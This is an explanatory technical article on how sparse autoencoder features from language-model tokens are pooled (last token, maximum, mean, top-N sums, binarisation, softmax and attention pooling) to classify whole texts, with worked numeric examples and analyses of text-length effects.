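# Pooling sparse autoencoder features across tokens to classify whole texts

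## Why must token features be combined before a text can be classified?

Text classification assigns one label to a whole text, such as positive or negative for a film review, or harmful or harmless for a chatbot prompt. One method that takes little compute is to run the text through a large language model, record the numbers the model computes internally, and train a small classifier on them. Since about 2024, researchers have also tried training the classifier on the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that converts the model's internal numbers into a short list of active "features". Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as sports statistics or the Golden Gate Bridge.

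An SAE produces a separate list of features for each token, which is roughly a word or a piece of a word, but the label applies to the whole text. Building a classifier therefore requires a pooling rule, which merges the lists into one. Researchers who chose different rules have reached different conclusions about whether SAE features are useful for classification.

### Tokens, layers and raw activations

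A language model splits its input into tokens, turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model used in much of the research on this question, has 42 layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, a multilayer perceptron then transforms each token's vector separately, and both add their results to a running sum called the residual stream (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*). Each token therefore has its own vector at every layer. This vector, the raw activation, contains several hundred to several thousand numbers, depending on the model.

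Models that generate text mostly read from left to right. At the fifth token, the model can use only tokens one to five, because it is trained to predict the next token and must not see that token in advance. In the review "The plot is thin, but I loved it", the activation at "thin" therefore can't take "loved" into account. Only the activation at the last token can draw on the whole input, and *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) notes that this favours reading the last token alone.

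The final token can draw on every earlier token, but its vector doesn't necessarily retain their information. *Causal2Vec* (2025) cites evidence that the final token's vector depends heavily on the tokens just before it, and *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) describes last-token reading as an information bottleneck, because everything useful in the text has to fit into one vector.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

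The individual numbers in a raw activation are hard to interpret. The usual explanation, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) presents as a hypothesis, is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so each dimension takes part in many unrelated concepts. An SAE tries to undo the overlap by spreading the same content over many more dimensions and allowing only a few of them to be active at once. In the form that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, use, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

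$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the raw activation at one token, a vector of $d$ numbers, and $f(x)$ is the list of $m$ feature values, where $m$ is much larger than $d$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the model's activation space, and the value of feature $i$ sets how much of direction $i$ goes into the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$. Lieberum and colleagues call the $m$ units "latents" to distinguish them from any concepts the model itself may use, but many other papers call them features.

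The function $\sigma$ produces the zeros, and there are three common choices:

- ReLU replaces every negative number by zero.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to OpenAI's models, keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, keeps a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold that the SAE learns separately for each feature, and sets it to zero otherwise.

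Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on using many features, weighted by $\lambda$. TopK needs no penalty because it fixes the number of active features. An SAE's L0 is the average number of active features per token, and $m$ is its width. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the two parts of the loss conflict, because at a fixed width, a lower L0 normally makes the reconstruction less accurate.

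A common measure of how much an SAE loses is its squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. A harsher test replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the language model and runs the rest of the model. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features, its predictions fell to the level of a model with about 10% of GPT-4's training compute, which shows that even a very large SAE discards information the model was using.

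Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, offer a case small enough to hold in the head. Their language model sorts news articles into four topics and has 768 numbers per token. Their SAE has 6,144 features and uses TopK with $K = 8$, so every token comes out as 8 positive values and 6,136 zeros. One of the features fires, meaning that it takes a value above zero, on tokens to do with sports statistics. (The model is a version of BERT, which reads in both directions, but the SAE step is the same.)

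An SAE is trained on activations from individual tokens, not on whole texts. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled their activations in buckets of about a million before training, and the loss above has no term that links one token to the next. An activation does carry context, because attention has already mixed in information from earlier tokens. But SAE training does not determine how to combine the features of a document's tokens to represent the whole document.

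### Probes, and how to pick features for them

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal values as its input. The standard choice is logistic regression. Given an input vector $v$, it computes the probability of the positive label as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot v + b)}}$$

and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to fit the labelled examples. With more inputs than examples, many different weights fit the training data perfectly and most of them are useless on new data, so practitioners add a penalty on the weights. An L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, shrinks all of them and leaves nearly all in use. An L1 penalty, the sum of their absolute values, drives many weights to exactly zero. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, put L2 on probes of raw activations, where information is spread over all dimensions,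 and L1 on probes of SAE features, where a handful ought to be enough. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic, made the same pairing.

A k-sparse probe goes further and uses at most $k$ features. Finding the best $k$ by trying every combination is hopeless: an SAE with 131,072 features has more than $10^{68}$ subsets of size 16. The usual shortcut scores each feature separately by the difference between its class means. If $P$ is the set of positive training texts, $N$ the set of negative ones, and $Z_{j,i}$ the value of feature $i$ for text $j$, the score is

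$$s_i = \left|\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j \in P} Z_{j,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} Z_{j,i}\,\right|$$

Kantamneni and colleagues fit a logistic regression on the $k$ features with the highest scores, using $k = 16$ for a probe that is easy to read and $k = 128$ for accuracy.

Ranking features by the difference between their mean activations on positive and negative texts favors features with large activations. A feature that averages 2.1 on positive texts and 0.9 on negative ones scores 1.2, so it ranks above a feature that averages 0.2 and 0.0, even though the second may distinguish the classes more reliably. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks features by the mutual information between the label and whether the feature fires, which ignores the size of the activation. The choice of method may matter little in practice. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on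 Google DeepMind's interpretability team got similar results whether they selected features by mean difference or with an L1 penalty.

Feature selection uses $Z_{j,i}$, which is one number per text, so the token values must be pooled before selection can start. The pooling rule therefore affects both which features the probe can use and the values they take.

Most of the experiments measure performance by AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two positive texts 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative texts 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on the score chosen as the cutoff between "yes" and "no".

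### One label, many tokens

The feature lists of a text with $T$ tokens form a table with $T$ rows and $m$ columns. With the SAE of Kerrigan and colleagues, the table for a 20-token headline has 122,880 cells, of which 160 are above zero. The table for a 300-token article has 1,843,200 cells, of which 2,400 are above zero. Each text has a single label, even though the tables differ in size.

Logistic regression has one weight per input and so needs the same number of inputs from every text, but texts in the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues range from 5 to 1,024 tokens. One could pad every text to the maximum length and concatenate its tokens' feature vectors. With an SAE of width 131,072, the probe would then need 134 million weights, while Kantamneni and colleagues train on at most 1,024 examples per dataset. Concatenation would also make "sports statistics at token 7" and "sports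 statistics at token 8" unrelated inputs, so the probe would have to learn the same concept separately at every position. Another option is to run the probe on each token and take the mean or maximum of its scores, but this still combines information across tokens, after the probe instead of before it.

This leaves rules that turn the $T$-by-$m$ table into a single list of $m$ numbers. A rule can keep the last row, take the maximum, mean or sum of each column, or compute a weighted average with learned weights. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues recommended this column-by-column aggregation for probes on a model's own neurons whenever the label describes a whole sequence. They gave the example of averaging activations over a text to identify its language. They also noted that a neuron that fires on French nouns and one that fires on French verbs look much the same after averaging, because nearly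 every French text contains both.

### Why use features at all?

All this is extra work compared with putting a probe on raw activations, and researchers have had two main reasons for taking it on.

One advantage of using SAE features is that the resulting classifier is readable, since each weight belongs to a feature and one can look up the texts on which that feature fires. Smith and colleagues were building a probe for harmful requests when they noticed that one of the features that best separated their two classes seemed to respond to question marks. Their harmful examples were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions. A probe could therefore have scored well by detecting punctuation, so they cleaned the data. Other methods may offer the same advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find a comparable flaw in another dataset, then showed that they could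 have found it by running an ordinary probe over a large corpus and looking at the tokens where it responded most strongly.

The other reason is the hope that feature probes generalise better. A probe on raw activations has thousands of free weights and can fit any accidental regularity in its training data. If an SAE has isolated the concepts that matter, a probe restricted to a few of them should be less likely to fail on unfamiliar texts. Smith and colleagues initially expected this but later became less confident in the argument, because an accidental regularity can have its own feature, as with the question-mark feature.

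Both reasons face a simple objection. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) are otherwise optimistic about SAEs as tools for discovering unknown concepts, but they observe in *Position* that a reconstruction contains "strictly less information" about a token than the original activation. The encoder computes $f(x)$ from $x$ alone, so a classifier given $x$ could compute $f(x)$ as its first step. The best possible classifier on features therefore cannot beat the best possible classifier on raw activations.

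Smith and colleagues measured the effect of the missing information on their harmful-request task by training one linear probe on $x$ and another on $\hat{x}$. On test prompts similar to the training data, the probe on $\hat{x}$ was worse by only 0.0018. On prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks absent from the training set, it was worse by 0.048, while the probe on $x$ still scored a nearly perfect 0.999. The missing information therefore mattered most on unfamiliar prompts, where SAEs were supposed to help. The 0.048 gap probably overstates the disadvantage of using features, because a linear probe on $\hat{x}$ is a restricted linear probe on $f(x)$, with $d$ free weights instead of $m$.

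Bricken and colleagues added the residual, $x - \hat{x}$, to the inputs of their feature classifier. Where features had done worse than raw activations, this closed the gap, which is consistent with the objection. Yet a classifier trained on the residual alone also did about as well as one trained on either features or raw activations. They suspect that the L1 penalty in SAE training shrinks feature values, leaving part of every feature in the residual. If so, much of the information about the label is in both the features and the residual, and the residual can't be treated as only what the features missed.

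The objection is sound, but it applies only to the best possible classifier, and a logistic regression trained on a thousand examples is far from that. Because the encoder is nonlinear, a linear probe on features can draw boundaries that a linear probe on raw activations cannot. When data are scarce, an input with less information may still give better results if a classifier can use it more easily.

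It also compares features with the raw activation *of the same token*. With pooling, an experimenter can compare features from 300 tokens with the raw activation of the last token alone, and no theorem establishes which should classify texts better. If the features do better, the cause may be the other 299 tokens, with the SAE contributing nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore ask that comparisons between SAE probes and raw-activation probes give both probes matched information.

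## What does each pooling rule keep, and what does it lose?

Take the five-token text "They scored twice tonight.", where the full stop counts as a token, and suppose an SAE has only three features. Feature A responds to sport and fires strongly on one word. Feature B responds to English prose and fires weakly on every token. Feature C responds to the end of a sentence and fires only on the full stop. The numbers are made up:

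| Token | A (sport) | B (English prose) | C (sentence end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| scored | 6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| twice | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| tonight | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| . | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

Below, $f_{t,i}$ is the value of feature $i$ at token $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $z_i$ is the pooled value of feature $i$.

### Last token, maximum, mean and sum

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C |
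|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | $z_i = f_{T,i}$ | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Maximum | $z_i = \max_t f_{t,i}$ | 6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Mean | $z_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t f_{t,i}$ | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Sum | $z_i = \sum_t f_{t,i}$ | 6 | 2.5 | 2 |

Reading only the last token loses feature A completely. The language model may have carried the information about sport to the full stop, but a probe can use it only if some feature fires there. Kantamneni and colleagues read the last token because everything the label depends on comes before it, and because most probing studies do the same.

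The result also depends on what the last token is. In one of the paper's datasets, which mixes human text with text from ChatGPT, the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. This flaw let a single feature that fires mainly on punctuation separate the classes with an AUC of 0.82.

One remedy is to give every text the same ending. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) classified sentences from company reports and news as about environmental, social or governance matters. It put each sentence inside a fixed prompt, often one that ended by asking for a yes-or-no answer, so the last token came just before the model's reply. Small changes to the prompt still changed accuracy by two to three percentage points on the 8-billion-parameter models.

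Max-pooling keeps each feature's highest value, wherever it occurs in the text, but loses how often the feature fired. If feature A has a value of 6 on all five tokens of a text, its pooled value is the same as if it had reached 6 on only one of them. A single mistaken firing can also set the value for the whole text.

Mean-pooling, by contrast, loses how strongly a feature fired on any single token. A value of 1.2 for feature A could come from one strong firing or from five weak ones. Feature C, which reaches 2, gets a lower mean than feature B, which never exceeds 0.5. The sum is the mean multiplied by $T$, so the two differ only by a constant factor unless texts vary in length, in which case the sum tends to grow with the text.

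Which loss matters depends on whether the label records the presence of a concept or its amount, because a pooling rule that detects a concept well can measure its amount poorly. Hazenoot and colleagues tested this by training probes on the raw activations of single sentences. They then built ten-sentence paragraphs with between zero and ten sentences about the concept, and measured the rank correlation between each paragraph's score and that number. With mean-pooling, the correlation was between 0.82 and 0.93 across four models and three topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and topic, a different rule had classified single sentences best, but in 10 of those 11 that rule had a lower correlation than mean-pooling. For governance with Qwen-3-8B, the correlation was 0.61 with max-pooling and 0.82 with mean-pooling.

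The maximum, the mean and the sum handle each feature separately and ignore token order, so none of them can show whether A and C fired on the same token. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes covariance pooling, which keeps this information for raw activations by multiplying pairs of values at each token and combining the products over the text. In the example, A times C is zero at every token, which shows that the two never fire together. An SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, so covariance probes compress the products into a few dimensions.

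### Selecting the top features, and binarising

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, added a selection step before the sum. At each token $t$ they kept only $S_t$, the set of the $N$ strongest features there, and then added up what was left:

$$z_i = \sum_{t\,:\,i \in S_t} f_{t,i}$$

With $N = 1$, the example gives (6, 1.5, 2). Feature B drops from 2.5 to 1.5 because A exceeds it at "scored" and C exceeds it at the full stop. The step removes features that are weak compared with others on the same token, even if they fire throughout the text. How much it removes depends on the SAE. Gallifant and colleagues chose SAEs with an L0 close to 100 and tried $N = 20$ and $N = 50$, so $N = 20$ kept about a fifth of the active features. On a TopK SAE with eight active features per token, neither setting would remove any features.

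Their "token level max activation pooling" picks the largest values within each token and then adds them across tokens. The name can mislead because in most other work on SAE probes, including that of Bricken and colleagues, "max-pooling" means taking each feature's largest value over the tokens, which would give feature B 0.5 instead of 1.5. They also label the setting without selection "top-0" or "no max pooling", although it keeps every feature. Their default method, "binarized and no max pooling", therefore sums all feature values and then applies a threshold.

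Binarisation replaces each pooled value by 1 or 0:

$$z_i^{\text{bin}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_i > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\theta$ matters more than it may seem. If $\theta = 0$, it makes no difference whether one binarises the sum, the mean or the maximum. Feature values are never negative, so each of the three is positive exactly when the feature fired at least once, and all three give (1, 1, 1). If $\theta = 1$, they disagree:

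- The sum gives (1, 1, 1).
- The maximum gives (1, 0, 1).
- The mean gives (1, 0, 0).

Gallifant and colleagues' formula applies a threshold of 1 to the sum, but they later describe binarisation as recording whether a feature was triggered above zero. Under the formula, feature B counts as present here even though its activation never exceeds 0.5 at any token. It would count as absent in a two-token text.

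Binarising after pooling discards both how strongly and how often a feature fired. Binarising each token first, with a threshold of zero, and then adding gives (1, 5, 1), the number of tokens on which each feature fired, but still discards how strongly it fired.

### Softmax weights and attention pooling

The rules so far are all fixed in advance and treat every token alike or pick out one value. A weighted average allows something in between. Softmax weighting, one of four aggregation rules that Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, applied to both raw activations and SAE features, gives larger values more weight:

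$$z_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_{t,i}\, f_{t,i}, \qquad w_{t,i} = \frac{e^{f_{t,i}}}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} e^{f_{s,i}}}$$

The weights for each feature are positive and add up to 1. For feature A, the value of 6 gets 99% of the weight, so the pooled value is 5.94, almost the maximum. For feature C, the value of 2 gets only 65%, so the pooled value is 1.30, between the mean of 0.4 and the maximum of 2. Feature B stays at 0.5. The rule therefore behaves like the maximum for strong features and moves towards the mean for weak ones. It needs no training, but it depends on scale. Multiplying every value by ten would make the pooled values nearly identical to the maximum.

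Attention pooling learns the weights. It has two vectors, a query $q$ and a value vector $v$, and training fits both to the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues applied it to raw activations $x_t$:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} e^{q \cdot x_s}}, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\,(v \cdot x_t)$$

The query $q$ sets each token's weight, and the value vector sets what each token contributes to the score. If $q$ is zero, all tokens have equal weight and the rule is mean-pooling with an ordinary linear probe.

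The same formula works on features. With $q = (0.5, 0, 0)$, the product $q \cdot f_t$ is 3 at "scored" and 0 elsewhere, so "scored" gets a weight of 0.83 and every other token 0.04. The weighted average of the features is (5.00, 0.5, 0.08). Feature C nearly vanishes because each token has a single weight for all its features, and "scored" gets most of the weight. Max-pooling avoids this because it can take A from one token and C from another. With attention pooling, training can shift the weight to whichever tokens help with the task, but this requires enough labelled texts to learn $q$ as well as $v$.

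Bricken and colleagues compared only last-token and max pooling. They called both "inherently lossy" and suggested that attention pooling might improve results for features and raw activations.

### Scoring, encoding and pooling in different orders

A classifier can pool the tokens and then score the result, or score every token and then pool the scores. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, call these embedding-based and instance-based aggregation. For a linear probe and the mean, the order makes no difference:

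$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t f_t\Big) + b \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \,(w \cdot f_t + b)$$

With weights $w = (1, -1, -2)$ and $b = 0$, the five token scores are −0.5, 5.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −4.5, and their mean is −0.1. The mean-pooled vector (1.2, 0.5, 0.4) also scores −0.1. The results differ once the logistic function turns scores into probabilities. The mean of the five token probabilities is 0.43, while the probability for the mean-pooled vector is 0.48.

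With the maximum, pooling the token scores gives a different result from pooling the features and then scoring them. The largest token score is 5.5. The max-pooled vector (6, 0.5, 2) scores only 1.5, because it combines the sport feature at "scored" with the negatively weighted sentence-end feature at the full stop. If all three weights were 1, the max-pooled vector would score higher, at 8.5 compared with 6.5 for the best token. Pooling the scores finds the single token that looks most like the positive class, while pooling the features combines evidence from several tokens, which can add up or cancel out.

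Scoring first also requires a probe that works at every token. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token and used the largest score over all tokens. This was worse than scoring the last token alone in all six combinations of model and concept, and it lowered AUC by up to 0.10 on truthfulness. The result is only weak evidence about max-pooling itself, because a direction that works at the end of an answer may give meaningless scores in the middle, and the experiment did not fit directions on all the pooled tokens.

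Averaging can also come before or after the SAE's encoder. To save computation, one could average the raw activations and encode the result once, but this does not give the average of the encoded features, because the encoder's last step sets low values to zero. Suppose that before this step feature A has the values −2, 6, −2, −2 and −2. Encoding each token with a ReLU gives 0, 6, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1.2. If we average first, the negative values from the four tokens without sport outweigh the positive value from the one with it, giving −0.4, which the ReLU turns into 0.

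With a ReLU, averaging before encoding either lowers a feature's value or leaves it unchanged, compared with encoding first. With JumpReLU, it can also raise the value. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a feature has pre-activation values of 0.5 and 2 on two tokens. Encoding first gives 0 and 2, with a mean of 1. Averaging first gives 1.25, which is above the threshold and so stays unchanged. In both cases, the SAE was never trained on averaged activations.

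### Why the maximum suits features better than raw dimensions

All these rules can be applied to raw activations, but the maximum then loses much of its meaning. A feature's value is zero when its concept is absent and positive when it is present, so the maximum of a sport feature is the strongest sign of sport in the text. A raw dimension mixes many concepts and can be negative. If a concept appears as a large negative value, the maximum discards it.

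Kantamneni and colleagues object that raw activations are unlikely to have "privileged dimensions". One could, at least roughly, rotate every activation in a model and adjust its weights to match without changing its outputs, so nothing ties a concept to a particular axis.

A two-dimensional example shows the consequence. Suppose a text has two tokens, with raw activations (−4, 0) and (1, 1). Taking the maximum of each dimension gives (1, 1), so the longer vector is lost. Rotating both vectors by 180 degrees gives (4, 0) and (−1, −1). This does not change the relation between the tokens, and a linear probe on single tokens would do equally well in either coordinate system. But the maximum is now (4, 0), so the shorter vector is lost instead, whereas rotating the original maximum would have given (−1, −1). The mean rotates with the vectors, from (−1.5, 0.5) to (1.5, −0.5).

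SAE features are also sparse, and sparsity favours the maximum. Boureau, Ponce and LeCun (2010) analysed this for binary features in *A Theoretical Analysis of Feature Pooling in Visual Recognition*. If a feature is on at each of $T$ positions independently with probability $\alpha$, its mean has expected value $\alpha$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/T}$, and its maximum is 1 with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^T$. To measure how well a rule separates two classes, they divided the difference between the class averages by the sum of the two standard deviations.

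The maximum can separate the classes better than the mean when a feature is rare, and worse when it is common. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens in positive texts and 0.01% in negative ones, and each text has 100 tokens, the maximum is 1 in 63% of positive texts and 1% of negative ones. The separation is 1.07 for the maximum and 0.90 for the mean. If a feature fires on 40% of tokens in positive texts and 20% in negative ones, and each text has 25 tokens, it fires at least once in practically every text of both classes. The separation is then 0.06 for the maximum and 1.12 for the mean.

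In an SAE with 16,384 features and an L0 of 100, each feature fires on 0.6% of tokens on average, so most features are in the range where max pooling can do well. Boureau and colleagues' calculation assumes that positions are independent, which they admit is false for images and is surely false for text too. It also ignores how strongly a feature fires.

In an experiment that comes close to a direct test, Fujikawa and Sato trained detectors for factual errors in answers from three language models on four question-answering datasets. Each detector had a layer of 256 ReLU features, placed either before or after the pooling step. Max-pooling did worse than mean-pooling in 9 of the 12 settings when they pooled raw activations, but better in all 12 when they pooled the ReLU features. For Llama 3.3 70B on the TriviaQA dataset, moving the ReLU layer before the pooling step raised the AUC of max-pooling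 from 0.880 to 0.937, while the AUC of mean-pooling went from 0.913 to 0.911.

Unlike an SAE's features, these were fitted to the labels during training. That may be why the order hardly mattered for the mean, since the network could adapt to either order, whereas an SAE's encoder is already fixed. The experiment supports max-pooling for non-negative features in general, but for SAE features only by analogy.

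Max-pooling can work on raw activations, despite the argument about axes. In Hazenoot and colleagues' experiments, which used raw activations throughout, it had the highest validation accuracy in 6 of the 12 combinations of model and topic. On social matters with Qwen-3-8B, its accuracy was 92.2%, against 91.1% for the mean and 90.3% for the last token. A likely reason is that a concept spread over thousands of dimensions raises many of them and lowers many others, and the maximum can still record the increases. Max-pooling does handicap raw activations, but how much depends on the task.

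Some SAEs have features that can take negative values. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes keeping the values that are largest in absolute size, so that one feature can represent two opposite concepts. Max-pooling over tokens would then miss the negative concept. In that paper's 35 probing tasks, mean-pooling did slightly better than max-pooling.

### Which tokens to include

Every rule except last-token reading also requires choosing which tokens to pool, since the model's input includes more than the words of the text.

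Many models take a start-of-text marker before the first word. Since nothing comes before the marker, its activation is the same in every text and carries no information about the label, but it can still distort the pooled vector. Suppose its feature values are (4, 0, 3). Adding it to the example changes the max-pooled vector from (6, 0.5, 2) to (6, 0.5, 3). The maximum for feature C is now at least 3 in every text, so sentence ends with a value of 2 no longer affect it. The marker also shifts the sum by the same amount in every text, which the probe's offset can absorb, but it shifts the mean by an amount that depends on the text's length.

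The start-of-text marker can also dominate token scores. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran their probe for ChatGPT text over a large corpus, the marker had the highest average score, 6.89. Taking the maximum of that probe's token scores would therefore give at least about 6.89 for every text, whether or not ChatGPT wrote it.

Padding causes a simpler error. Software usually processes texts in batches, adding padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. If the five-token example is padded to eight positions and feature A does not fire on the padding, averaging over all eight lowers its value from 1.2 to 0.75. If the padding comes after the text, the last position holds a padding token instead of the last word. *AbsTopK* and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* average only over non-padding tokens.

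Chat models add tags that show where each speaker's turn begins. Including these tags in the input and pooling over them are separate decisions. Bricken and colleagues found that the texts used to train the language model, the SAE and the classifier must all include the tags or all omit them. Adding the tags to the classifier's data improved their feature probes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* excludes special tokens from pooling and pools only the part of the text that carries the concept (the answer for truthfulness, the whole review for sentiment). The same reasoning applies to fixed instructions. If every prompt contains the words "is this text about sport?", a sport feature will fire in every prompt, and max-pooling over the instruction will hide weaker mentions of sport in the text itself.

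Truncating long texts can give two pooling rules different text to work from. Kantamneni and colleagues truncate from the left, which preserves the final token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* takes the mean over at most 64 tokens but uses the last token of inputs of up to 128. For a 128-token text, the last-token probe can draw on twice as much text as the mean-pooled probe, so a difference in their accuracy may not be due to the pooling rule.

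## How does the length of a text change its pooled features?

Texts in a single set of experiments can differ in length by a factor of 200. A simple model shows how length affects each pooling rule. Like the calculation by Boureau and colleagues, it treats tokens as independent. In real text, a feature that fires on one word often fires on neighbouring words too, so the numbers below are a more reliable guide to the direction of each effect than to its size.

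With last-token reading, the probe receives the features of one token regardless of the text's length, so the chance that a feature misfires (fires although its concept is absent) stays the same. With every other pooling rule, the probe's input depends on $T$, the number of tokens.

### Misfires accumulate in the maximum

If a feature misfires with probability $p$ on each token, the chance that its maximum is above zero is $1-(1-p)^T$, by the formula given earlier.

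If a feature misfires independently on each token with probability $p = 0.001$, the chance of at least one misfire is 1% for a text of 10 tokens, 9.5% for 100 tokens and 63% for 1,000 tokens. The chance is lower when misfires cluster. If the same number of misfires come in runs of five, the chance at 1,000 tokens drops to about 18%, because there are only a fifth as many runs as misfires.

Longer texts also give a feature more chances to fire correctly, so longer is not always worse. Suppose a feature fires on 1% of tokens in positive texts and on 0.1% of tokens in negative ones:

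| Tokens | Fires at least once, positive texts | Fires at least once, negative texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 54 points |
| 255 | 92% | 23% | 70 points |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 37 points |
| 3,000 | 100% | 95% | 5 points |

Boureau and colleagues derived where the gap peaks. For firing rates $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ in the two classes, the best length is

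$$T^* = \left|\,\ln\frac{\ln(1-\alpha_2)}{\ln(1-\alpha_1)} \Big/ \ln\frac{1-\alpha_1}{1-\alpha_2}\,\right|$$

which gives 255 tokens here. Halving both rates roughly doubles it. Since the features of an SAE fire at very different rates, no single text length suits them all.

The table records only whether a feature fired, not how strongly. If real firings reach 6 and misfires never exceed 1, the maximum separates the classes at any length. But the maximum also tends to rise with length. For values that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, Boureau and colleagues give the expected maximum over $T$ tokens as $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{T}$, which is 2.9 for 10 tokens, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. A cutoff that works for short texts is then too low for long ones, even if their content does not differ.

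Bricken and colleagues estimated that max-pooling gave their probe about 100 times as many active features per prompt as reading only the last token. A text of $T$ tokens can have at most $T$ times as many distinct active features as its average token, so their prompts must have averaged at least 100 tokens or so, and more if features recurred within a prompt. They suggested that the extra features might explain why their max-pooled probe did worse on prompts written by people, since it had more ways to overfit the synthetic prompts it was trained on. This is plausible, but they were unsure of it, and their estimate doesn't distinguish features that fired by mistake from features that reflected real content elsewhere in the prompt.

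### The mean dilutes brief signals and sharpens steady ones

For the mean, suppose every token adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a feature's value, and one token in each positive text adds a signal $s$. Averaging divides the signal by $T$ but the noise only by $\sqrt{T}$. The ratio of signal to noise is

$$\frac{s/T}{\sigma/\sqrt{T}} = \frac{s}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}$$

so it falls as the text gets longer. If instead every token of a positive text is higher by a small amount $\delta$, averaging leaves that shift intact while the noise shrinks, and the ratio is $\delta\sqrt{T}/\sigma$. With $s = 10\sigma$ and $\delta = 0.1\sigma$, the two cases mirror each other:

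| Tokens | Signal on one token | Signal on every token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 3.2 |

Most labels fall between these extremes. If $k$ tokens carry the signal, the ratio is $ks/(\sigma\sqrt{T})$, so a longer text helps the mean only if $k$ grows faster than $\sqrt{T}$. In film reviews it probably does, because longer reviews tend to contain more opinion. If a single harmful request is pasted into a file, $k$ stays the same as the rest of the file gets longer, so the ratio falls.

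SAE features are exactly zero on most tokens, which keeps $\sigma$ small, so a diluted value may still stand out. But dilution can cause a useful feature to be dropped earlier, when the experimenter selects features by the difference between class means. For example, in texts of 1,000 tokens, a feature that reaches 6 on one token of every positive text and is zero everywhere else separates the classes perfectly, but after mean-pooling its class means differ by only 0.006. A feature that averages 0.51 in positive texts and 0.50 in negative ones has a difference of 0.010, so it ranks higher. With max-pooling, the first feature's difference would be 6.

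Mean-pooled features are also noisier for short texts, because an average over 10 tokens has ten times the standard deviation of an average over 1,000. If the probe's cutoff is half a single-token standard deviation above the average for negative texts, noise alone puts about 6% of negative 10-token texts over the cutoff and practically none of the 1,000-token ones. Mean-pooling therefore produces false positives mostly on short texts, while max-pooling produces them mostly on long texts.

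Softmax weighting gives a value close to the maximum in short texts and closer to the mean in long ones. The sport feature that fired once with a value of 6 had a pooled value of 5.94 in the five-token example. It would have a pooled value of 4.82 in a text of 100 tokens and 1.73 in one of 1,000, because the zeros at the other tokens take up more of the total weight as the text gets longer. Attention pooling has the same weakness. If the learned query gives the one relevant token 3,000 times the weight of any other, that token has 75% of the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 0.3% in a text of 900,000.

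The maximum should beat the mean when only a few tokens carry the evidence and the feature's misfires are either rarer than about one per text or clearly weaker than its real firings. The mean should do better when the evidence runs through the whole text, or when the feature fires at least once in nearly every text of both classes. *LMK > CLS* (2026), a paper on turning texts into single vectors for search, also warns that mean-pooling can underperform when the critical evidence is in a small subset of tokens.

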